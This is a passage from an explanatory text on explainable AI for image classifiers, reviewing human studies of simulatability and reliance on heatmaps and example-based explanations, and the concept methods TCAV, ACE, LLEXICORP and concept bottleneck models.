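Participants were much worse at predicting the network's output when it was wrong. Across all groups, they were right about 79.4% of the photos in which the network had correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of those in which it had missed one. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, although it was correct on only six of the 14 photos. People seem to have mostly asked themselves whether they could see a cat, and assumed that the network could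 too. The numbers for each kind of outcome are only a rough guide, because the order of the photos wasn't fully balanced and there were no photos in which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent.

The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Those with heatmaps more often mentioned parts of the animal, such as a horse's legs, tail and belly, while those without more often mentioned the background and colour. But knowing that legs matter isn't enough to predict the label of a new photo in which the legs are half hidden. People also need to know how much the score falls when the legs are missing and whether something else can make up for it, which a heatmap of another photo doesn't show.

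Heatmaps were especially unhelpful for animals that the network had missed, because they usually highlighted very little. The paper also warns that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as poor contrast.

The study deliberately used photos of medium difficulty. In pilot tests, people could easily predict the outcome when the network's score was high, but could hardly predict it when the score was close to the threshold. A random sample of photos might therefore give a different accuracy. Still, the study and the results for foxes together suggest that the large gain on huskies and wolves is a best case, in which the classifier follows one simple rule about a large region of the photo.

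### Predicting part of a model

Much of the recent work on simulatability is about language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, tests whether people and language models can use a model's written explanations to predict its answers. For vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a study in which 21 people predicted the behaviour of individual features inside a model.

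The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that each one stands for something a person can name. The experimenters chose two features that the autoencoder had learned from the CUB bird photos, one that responded to leafless branches and one that responded to bodies of water. Participants described what each feature responded to, then estimated whether its response to each of ten photos would be low, medium or high. Five of the photos were among those that activated the feature most strongly, and five were random. Each photo received 16 ratings.

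This is a more precise test than asking for the label, since people have to say where and how strongly one part of the model will respond. But the conditions favoured good predictions. The experimenters picked two features that are easy to name, and they removed the answers of people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. Photos with a lot of water are also easy to tell from random ones. Good predictions would show that some features are understandable, but not that a typical feature is. They also wouldn't show that people could predict the species label, which depends on how the model combines many features. Still, learning that a bird classifier has a feature for water would be useful, since people who expect it to look only at plumage wouldn't guess this.

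### Can people predict without understanding?

Colin and colleagues say that we understand a classifier's rules if we can use them to predict its output. Researchers can measure this ability, but it doesn't always match understanding, since a person can predict the output without understanding the rules, or understand the rules without being able to predict the output.

The easiest way to predict an accurate classifier's label is to know the right answer. Suppose a sparrow classifier labels 95% of photos correctly and an ornithologist 97%. Both are right on at least 92% of the photos, so the ornithologist can predict at least that share of the classifier's labels by giving their own answers, while knowing nothing about the classifier. If the test photos are chosen so that the classifier gets half of them wrong, and the ornithologist is equally accurate on both halves, this strategy predicts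 only 50% of the labels. A simulatability test therefore needs many photos that the classifier gets wrong. A high score on an ordinary set of photos is very weak evidence that people understand the classifier.

The same problem affects replacing the participants with language models, which would make the tests much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can bypass the explanation. For example, a model that can recognise the sparrow as a Savannah on its own can guess that the classifier chose that label without using the explanation.

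People can also predict correctly from a rule that differs slightly from the classifier's. Someone who believes the original husky classifier detects snow, rather than any light background, will predict nearly all of its labels correctly until they see a husky on pale sand. Counterfactual simulation is better at exposing this error, because the experimenter can replace the snow with sand and ask the person what happens to the label. Forward simulation can expose it only if the test happens to include such a photo.

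If a person could predict the classifier correctly on every possible photo, including edited ones, it would be hard to dispute that they understand it in the sense that matters to someone who only wants to know what it will do. But no experiment covers every possible photo. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study answered 21 questions each, and with so few, a person who thinks the classifier relies on snow can easily get the same score as one who thinks it relies on a light background.

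### Can people understand without predicting?

A developer who has read the sparrow classifier's code and knows all six concept weights may still be unable to predict its label for a given photo. When the evidence for the two species is nearly equal, a slight change in the value for "striped chest" can change the label, and nobody can estimate that value precisely by eye. The developer fully understands the classifier's last step and could explain any label after seeing the concept values, but would do badly in a forward simulation test on such photos.

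The participants who noticed that a network was sensitive to a horse's legs are a weaker example. They may have learned something true about the network, but too little to predict its outputs. A defender of the definition can say that the low score correctly reflects their partial understanding. That answer works less well for the developer, whose only obvious gap in knowledge is the values that only the network can compute.

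Sometimes a person who understands a classifier knows that they can't predict it. After studying the fox photos, a participant might correctly conclude that the network has no consistent way to separate the two species. That conclusion would help someone decide whether to use the network on foxes, but the participant would score no better than someone guessing. An experiment could account for this by asking participants how confident they are in each prediction. In the study of cats and horses, which included this question, people with heatmaps were no more or less confident than those without.

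Understanding a classifier can also include knowing why it behaves as it does. The developers of the doctor and nurse classifier traced its bias to the training photos, and a prediction test would not have measured whether they knew the cause.

A prediction test is therefore a good measure of whether people have learned a classifier's rule, provided that it includes many of the classifier's mistakes, hides the explanations and varies the features that people might confuse. Developers and auditors often need to predict how a classifier will label new photos. Users of a bird app don't, since the app shows them the label. They have to decide whether to believe it, and being able to predict the label "Savannah sparrow" doesn't tell them whether the bird is one.

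## Whether an explanation helps people decide when to rely on the classifier

A birdwatcher who sees the label "Savannah sparrow" can accept or reject it. Appropriate reliance means accepting the label when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong label is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Human-AI team accuracy is the share of cases in which a person using the classifier's output makes the correct final decision. Researchers call the team complementary if it is more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone.

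### How trust can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photos as Savannah or Le Conte's sparrows and gets 80 right. Two groups of beginners check the labels, one with heatmaps and one without. Because there are only two species, anyone who rejects a wrong label gets the right answer.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
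| Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Labels accepted in total | 76 | 92 |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 80 |

The beginners with heatmaps accept many more labels and would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But eight of the additional labels they accept are right and eight are wrong, so both groups score 80, the same as the classifier alone.

If $p$ is the share of labels that are right, $a$ the share of right labels people accept, and $r$ the share of wrong labels they reject, team accuracy is

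$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

If an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept any label, right or wrong, the share of correct labels they accept, $a$, rises by 0.1 and the share of wrong labels they reject, $r$, falls by 0.1. Team accuracy then changes by $0.1 \times (2p - 1)$, where $p$ is the classifier's accuracy. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, this is a gain of six points, although nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. If half the labels are wrong, the gain is zero. An increase in team accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $a$, $r$ and $p$ separately.

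### HIVE

For HIVE, Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree checks whether a photo contains something similar to a stored prototype, and the answer determines which prototype it checks next, until it reaches a species. In pilot tests, the full explanations from the two prototype models overwhelmed people, so Kim and colleagues simplified them. For ProtoTree, participants made only the last two of up to ten decisions.

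In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The species names were hidden so that nobody could answer from their own knowledge of birds.

| Explanation | Photos | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
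| ProtoTree | birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

When people saw Grad-CAM explanations of a bird classifier's predictions, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. People rejected wrong predictions most often with ProtoPNet, but they still accepted more than half of them.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. But nobody in HIVE judged predictions without explanations. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, with the names hidden as well, its members would have had no relevant information. People who saw these explanations were bad at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but we can't tell from HIVE how much the explanations raised acceptance, since people may accept most predictions anyway.

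The distinction task makes it harder to simply agree with a prediction. Participants saw four predictions for the same photo, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, people chose correctly for 71.2% of the photos the classifier had labelled correctly, but only 26.4% of those it had mislabelled. BagNet's figures were 45.6% and 32.0%. Kim and colleagues tested the prototype models only on correctly labelled photos, where people scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

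People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps may have been identifying the label the classifier chose rather than the correct one. When Kim and colleagues asked them which label the classifier had chosen, they were right for 53.6% of the wrongly labelled photos, about twice as often as they identified the correct species. A heatmap can therefore show people which label the classifier chose without helping them judge whether that label is correct.

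Participants also often didn't see the resemblance between a part of the photo and the prototype that the prototype models matched to it. The correlation between their similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was close to zero, at 0.06, and Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet in either task. Participants understood how a decision tree works, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example correctly, but they couldn't use ProtoTree's tree to tell whether a prediction was right.

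People still wanted explanations, even though the explanations had barely helped them find mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it to the model they had just used. On average, participants wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for a medium-risk use such as automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars. They were willing to give up the most accuracy where mistakes are most dangerous. The questions were hypothetical, though, and nobody had to use the less accurate model.

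Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that their tasks are far from real use. They would prefer to test people who use such a system, such as bird experts choosing between explanation methods for a species classifier.

### Matching one bird with another

Other explanations have helped people catch mistakes. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents classifiers that compare a photo with training photos piece by piece. One of them, CHM-Corr, first finds the 50 training photos most similar overall to the new photo. It then divides the new photo into 49 patches, looks for the matching patch in each training photo, and ranks the 50 photos again by their five best-matching pairs of patches. It labels the new photo with the most common species among the top 20. The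 explanation shows people up to five training photos of that species, with boxes that link the matched parts.

In the bird experiment, 355 lay people judged whether labels were right, with about 60 for each form of explanation. Before each trial, they saw six typical photos of the predicted species. They then saw the new photo, the label, the classifier's confidence and, in most groups, an explanation. Half the labels were wrong. The table compares CHM-Corr with a standard network that gave no explanation and with a simpler classifier that showed similar training photos without boxes.

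| What people saw besides the label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| similar photos | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| similar photos with matched parts | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

People were less critical when the photos had no boxes, probably because a wrong label comes with photos of a similar-looking bird. In one case, both classifiers labelled a Sayornis, a kind of flycatcher, as an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw the ordinary similar photos accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's explanation rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that CHM-Corr's photos were more varied and contained more evidence against the label. Some of its boxes also fell on the background, which may have made people suspicious.

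Each classifier had its own test photos and made its own mistakes, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference between these groups. A better comparison is with another group that saw CHM-Corr's explanations with the boxes hidden. That group's accuracy was 65.7%, so the boxes seem to add about four percentage points.

The benefit also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. On ordinary test photos of birds, these classifiers are right about 85% of the time. If people accepted and rejected labels at the rates in the table, the formula gives an accuracy of 82.6% with no explanation, 81.1% with matched parts and 86.8% with similar photos. Similar photos would come first, even though they misled people most, because people who saw them accepted nearly every label and most labels would be right. Matched parts would give higher accuracy than no explanation only if the classifier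 were right less than about 76% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might behave differently if they knew that mistakes were rare. But someone using the classifier to record a rare species may care much more about catching wrong labels than about overall accuracy, and matched parts are the best of the three for that.

People did best without explanations on ImageNet's photos of everyday objects, scoring 81.6%, compared with 77.2% with CHM-Corr and 75.8% with plain similar photos. Nguyen and colleagues think explanations may hinder people who already know what the objects look like.

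Several differences between the experiments could explain why HIVE's participants got so little from explanations that also matched parts of birds. They knew neither the predicted species nor what it normally looks like. Participants in the later experiment had its name and six typical photos, so they could check the label against the bird, and the boxes showed them which parts to compare. These participants had also passed a short test without a mistake before starting. Finally, HIVE compared performance with guessing, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared it with that of a group without explanations. We can't tell which difference mattered most, but the first is the most plausible, because an explanation can't replace knowing what the right answer looks like.

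### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

If that is correct, experts should benefit more than lay people. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with experts and repeated the first with lay people. They randomly assigned participants to see either a classifier's score alone or the same score with a heatmap. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faulty items and accuracy on sound ones, so that the rarer faulty items count as much as the sound ones.

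In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards. Their balanced accuracy was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with heatmaps. Workers with heatmaps relied on the classifier more appropriately, accepting more of its right predictions (98.6% instead of 93.5%) and overruling more of its wrong ones (96.9% instead of 86.4%). They took no longer, and almost three-quarters of them did better than the classifier alone. The heatmaps marked where a board differed from a faultless one. An experienced worker can look there and see whether a component is missing, so knowing where to look is nearly enough for this task. Heatmaps helped lay people recruited online almost as much, raising their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers.

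The results of the second experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, were less clear. With heatmaps, the radiologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8%. They accepted 82.1% of the right predictions, up from 72.4%, but overruled 50.8% of the wrong ones, down from 57.7%. They accepted more predictions of both kinds, which raised their accuracy because most predictions were right.

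The reported rates imply that the classifier was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so the figures for wrong predictions are imprecise. They also imply that the radiologists read about 79% of the X-rays correctly with heatmaps and 71% without, while the classifier alone was right on 90%. But the classifier missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists in both groups found about 90% of them. The heatmaps helped mainly by reducing false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary CT scans. They didn't help the radiologists find more lesions.

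### Dermatologists with reasons for melanoma

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave clinicians an explanation that lists the features that led to a classifier's diagnosis and outlines them on the image. The classifier, a concept bottleneck model, looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two.

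In the study's three phases, 116 clinicians diagnosed images without AI, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and then with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Their mean balanced accuracy was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%, respectively. The classifier's diagnosis clearly helped, but the further gain from the explanation was not significant (p = 0.34). Explanations nevertheless raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the classifier by 18%. With explanations, clinicians also agreed with the classifier's wrong diagnoses slightly more often (67.9% versus 63.0%), though this difference could be due to chance.

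As in the invented sparrow example, people became more confident but hardly more accurate. The paper's title accurately mentions only trust and confidence, but a hospital could easily take it as evidence that the explanations improve diagnosis. Other medical studies have the same ambiguity. Four of the seven medical imaging studies in the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations increased trust, but that alone doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

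A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result for accuracy. In this study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the classifier's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also had the explanation (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half a correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

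Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The new classifier was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and they saw only the explanation the classifier was most confident about instead of all of them, as in the earlier version. The experiment changed all three at once, so it can't show which of them helped. If the shorter explanation did, this would support Miller's finding that people prefer one or two causes to many.

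A second look at the images could also explain the gain. Every dermatologist saw the images first without explanations and then with them. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology studies to argue that doctors rarely remember individual images, but doctors may still improve with practice or pay more attention the second time. Neither melanoma study had a group that saw the images twice without explanations, and neither used placebo explanations.

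The follow-up also used eye tracking as a rough measure of effort. With explanations, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points per image on average, both when they agreed with the classifier (16.7, compared with 14.2 without explanations) and when they disagreed (22.7, compared with 19.6), so having reasons to check did not save them any effort.

### Chest X-rays with boxes or examples

A 2024 experiment in the journal *Radiology* compared two forms of explanation. In it, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the important regions, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so the results show how people react to good-looking explanations,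 whether or not a real classifier could produce them.

| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians made more accurate diagnoses with boxes than with the other explanation when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, accuracy didn't differ significantly, and about three out of four diagnoses in both groups were wrong. The physicians' confidence in their diagnoses didn't differ significantly between the two explanations, so they were probably unaware of the effect on their accuracy.

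Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. One of them, Paul Yi, concludes that developers should consider how the form of an explanation affects reliance. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

Interviews suggest that trust and the ability to find errors can come from different explanations. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists discussed several ways to explain how an AI system judged how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but didn't show enough about how the system reached the stage. They most trusted a type that followed their own clinical reasoning, though it also took more mental effort.

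Experiments like these are rare in medicine. A 2026 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* covers 371 publications on explainable AI in cancer imaging, of which 178 (48%) didn't validate the explanations at all. Researchers who did mostly asked experts or users for their judgment, and only ten publications relied on quantitative measures alone. The fact that an expert finds a heatmap plausible doesn't show that it helps doctors diagnose more accurately.

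### What the remedies achieve and cost

One proposed remedy for over-reliance is to explain several labels, so that people compare alternatives before they accept the first one. In HIVE's distinction task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four species but hardly did better than guessing when the classifier was wrong. A written list of alternatives may even do harm. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists used advice from a language model. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when the model listed several possible diagnoses, although doctors are used to such lists. They made the best diagnoses when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. These results may not carry over to image classifiers, but they are a good reason to test the remedy before adopting it.

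Another idea is to delay the advice until people have examined the image themselves. Senoner and colleagues mention a broader family of such measures, called cognitive forcing, which make people think about a recommendation before accepting it. Looking first is evidently not enough, because the physicians in the chest X-ray experiment had to open each image before they saw any advice, and most of them still made the wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Writing down a diagnosis first, which they did not have to do, might make physicians more willing to defend it. To measure the effect of delay, an experimenter would have to show the advice immediately to some people and later to others, and weigh any benefit against the additional time.

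The best evidence for showing people reasons against a label comes from CHM-Corr, which Nguyen and colleagues did not design for this purpose. Its users rejected 12 percentage points more of the wrong labels than people who had no explanation, but also four points more of the right ones. A list designed to give evidence for and against a label might do better or worse. For the sparrow, it could include the streaked chest as evidence for "Savannah" and the buff face as evidence against it, and the birdwatcher could check both.

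Telling people how confident the classifier is seems to help less than one might expect. Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians in the last phase of the 2024 melanoma study trusted the classifier's uncertain diagnoses just as much as its certain ones, even though they could see which were which.

A designer can instead use the classifier's confidence to decide which photos people should check. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of letting the classifier label the photos it was confident about and having people judge its labels for the rest. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of CHM-Corr from 85.4% to 87.9%, and that of the standard network, which gave no explanations, from 86.1% to 88.6%. The gain was the same with and without explanations, so it came from dividing the work. On birds, people and CHM-Corr together reached 86.3%, slightly more than CHM-Corr alone but less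 than the 87.4% that the standard network reached alone.

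## Explaining a decision by concepts

The heatmaps of the foxes only showed people where to look, whereas a concept-based explanation names the property the network used there.

Some properties aren't confined to one part of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model that scores photos for how strongly they suggest a doctor. A developer who worries about bias wants to know whether the person being a woman affected the score. A heatmap can't show this, because the face, the hair and the clothes may all indicate that the person is a woman, and each also carries other information.

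### Three meanings of "concept"

A concept is a property that people can name or recognise and that corresponds to something the model computes. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, concede that concepts are hard to define precisely and instead list what a good concept-based explanation needs. Each example of a concept should mean something by itself, and mean the same to different people. The examples should look alike and differ from those of other concepts. The concept should also be necessary for the classifier to recognise the class. A patch of streaked feathers could meet all these requirements, but a single brown pixel fails the first because it means nothing by itself.

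Researchers use the word "concept" for a phrase people already understand, such as "striped chest", for a set of examples, such as 50 photos of striped chests, and for a direction in the model's internal features. For every photo, a layer of the network computes a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If photos of striped chests lie mostly towards one side of this space, moving a photo's point towards that side makes the photo "more striped" in the network's representation.

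A concept-based explanation shows people a phrase, such as "striped chest", but the network computes only with numbers. The method uses a folder of example photos to find a direction in those numbers that matches the phrase. If most of the photos show a bird on a fence post, the direction may stand for fence posts, but the explanation will still show "striped chest".

### TCAV, step by step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It is a post hoc method, so the classifier needs no retraining, and users can ask about any concept they can find pictures of.

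To test whether stripes matter for "Savannah", the user collects images of striped things and a batch of random images. Software runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer $l$, records the layer's output $f_l(x)$ for each image $x$, and fits a linear boundary between the two sets of outputs. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the side with the striped images.

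Next comes the effect on the label. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that turns the layer's output into the raw score for label $k$. The directional derivative measures how quickly this score rises if the layer's output moves a tiny distance $\epsilon$ towards the concept:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

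Suppose the layer has only two outputs and the vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). For one Savannah photo, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the derivative is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, so more stripes would raise the score. For another, the gradient is (0.1, −0.4) and the derivative is −0.16, so more stripes would lower the score.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive. If the class has $n$ images and the derivative is positive for $n^+$ of them, the score is

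$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{n^+}{n}$$

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 Savannah photos, the TCAV score is 0.8. TCAV is a global explanation because it gives one number for a whole class.

Any two sets of images produce a boundary, even if both are random, so even a meaningless concept gets a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5, the expected value for a concept unrelated to the label. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test, and "striped" scored highest among the concepts that passed.

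### What a TCAV score leaves open

The score is the fraction of photos in which the derivative is positive, regardless of its size. A concept that would raise the "Savannah" score slightly in every photo gets 1.0, while one that would raise it a great deal in 60 of 100 photos and lower it slightly in the other 40 gets 0.6. A positive derivative also doesn't show whether the stripes in a particular photo produced its label, and it can occur even when the photo contains no stripes.

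The direction may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues collected photos for the concept "CEO" and sorted photos of stripes by their similarity to the resulting vector. The three most similar showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs wore suits. This check takes little effort, and anyone who uses TCAV on sparrows should do it before trusting a score for "striped chest".

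The best evidence that the scores can be right comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues knew roughly what the networks used to classify images. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on photos without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have used the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed these results for cabs and cucumbers.

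Fifty people recruited online saw heatmaps from two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But none of them saw the TCAV scores, so the experiment can't show that people would have understood those better.

### Finding concepts without a list

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. A birdwatcher would ask about streaks and throats but probably not about fence posts. Ghorbani and colleagues developed automated concept-based explanation (ACE) to search for concepts without requiring someone to name them first.

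ACE takes a trained classifier and about 50 images of one class. It cuts up each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture, and resizes each piece to the classifier's input size. The classifier turns each piece into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups pieces with similar numbers. After discarding pieces that fit their group poorly, ACE treats each remaining group as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

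Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the label "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They looked at 50 training images and found jerseys in 48 of them. For police vans, the most important concepts were the tyres and the police logo. When they removed the five most important concepts from test images, the classifier got wrong more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

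ACE could find the grass behind the Savannah sparrows even if nobody suspected it mattered. It would miss a shortcut that appears in only a few photos, because it discards rare segments, and a sepia tint, because no segment isolates the tint.

ACE returns unnamed groups of image pieces, so somebody has to name each one, and people don't always agree on the name. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people for one word per group, 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym. A group of brown, streaky patches could be "stripes", "feathers" or "dry grass", and a reader who sees only the chosen word can't tell that other names were possible.

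### Letting a language model choose the names

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to name the concepts. It first applies concept relevance propagation, which passes the label's score back through a convolutional network to find the channels (the filters of a layer) that contributed most. For each of the top five channels, it retrieves the images in which that channel mattered most. GPT-4o names what these images have in common and relates that name to the highlighted part of the photo being classified. It then merges the five accounts into a short text.

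For a photo that the network VGG16 labelled "American chameleon", the explanatory text lists lizards (40.62%), elongated shapes with distinct edges (21.35%), green leaves or stems (21.29%), scaly texture (8.60%) and circular holes, which it matches to the animal's eye (8.14%). The mention of leaves is useful, because few people would list them as a feature of a lizard. But the percentages add up to exactly 100, so they seem to be shares of the combined contribution of these five channels alone. A layer of VGG16 can have hundreds of channels, and the text omits how much the others contributed.

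For a photo of a cheeseburger, the third most relevant channel had the name "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", and its heatmap highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and often come with cheeseburgers, which supports the label.

That may be true, but the instructions make such an account easy to produce. GPT-4o must decide whether the highlighted part is the named thing, resembles it or tends to occur with it in real life. It can also answer that the channel is irrelevant, but a model that can invent connections will rarely need to. In a survey of 21 volunteers, 65% of the ratings were in agreement that the explanation of a concept was useful for understanding the prediction, but this doesn't measure whether the names were correct. To test a name, an experimenter could show the network new photos of fries, pencils and wooden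 sticks and record how strongly the channel responds to each.

### Concept bottleneck models

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that the model's "mild" score responded to a kind of aneurysm typical of moderate disease. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to make the model give these aneurysms less weight for mild cases. TCAV cannot do this because it only examines the model.

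Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts into the classifier. As in the sparrow classifier, one part, $g$, predicts the concepts and another, $f$, computes the label from them. Training requires images annotated with both the label and the concepts. For the CUB birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the last step was a weighted sum for each species.

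They compared three ways of training. Independent training teaches $f$ with the true concept values, sequential training teaches it with the values that a finished $g$ predicts, and joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

$$L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g(x), c_j)$$

The first term penalises wrong labels and the second wrong concepts. A small $\lambda$ lets the model sacrifice correct concepts for correct labels.

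| Model | Species wrong | Concept values wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The standard network does not predict concepts, so Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to its internal features after training it, as TCAV does. These classifiers predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did.

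The low concept errors are less impressive than they look. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every photo of a species the attributes that most photos of that species had. Every photo of a Savannah sparrow is therefore labelled as showing a striped chest, even if the bird has its back to the camera. A network can do well on such labels by recognising the species first and filling in its usual attributes, whereas a reader of the explanation would assume that it identified the species from the attributes.

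Most later work uses the same bird dataset, CUB. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on these models since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them. They object to its noisy, missing and subjective annotations, and point out that it is unclear what practical difference correcting a bird's attributes would make. Better data is expensive because annotating 100 concepts costs about 100 times as much as annotating one.

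To test the effect of the background directly, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photos and pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for testing. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test photos, and the joint bottleneck model in 48.2%. Concepts helped, probably because many species share each attribute, so the model saw each attribute against many backgrounds. But the joint model's error on ordinary photos was only 19.9%, so its concept detectors had evidently come to rely on scenery to some extent too.

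### Changing a concept by hand

An intervention is a user's change to a predicted concept, after which the model computes the label again. Suppose the last step of a sparrow classifier is

$$\text{Savannah score} = -0.5 + 2.0 \times \text{striped chest} - 1.5 \times \text{warm-coloured chest}$$

and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score $s$ into a probability. For a photo taken in poor light, the classifier detects neither concept, so both values are 0. The score is −0.5 and the probability of "Savannah" is 0.38, so the classifier answers "Le Conte's". A birdwatcher sees faint streaks and sets "striped chest" to 1. The score becomes 1.5, the probability 0.82, and the label changes to "Savannah".

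The user needed to recognise streaks, which is easier than recognising the species. The change also provides a contrastive explanation: the classifier predicted "Le Conte's" rather than "Savannah" because it missed the streaks. This explanation describes the classifier's behaviour. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention replaces the model's prediction about a concept and doesn't predict what would happen if the concept changed in the world.

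The second part of the model often takes raw concept scores, which have no fixed maximum, so there is no obvious value for "present". Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the raw scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also change related concepts together, so a user who says the wing is black doesn't also have to mark red, blue and yellow as absent.

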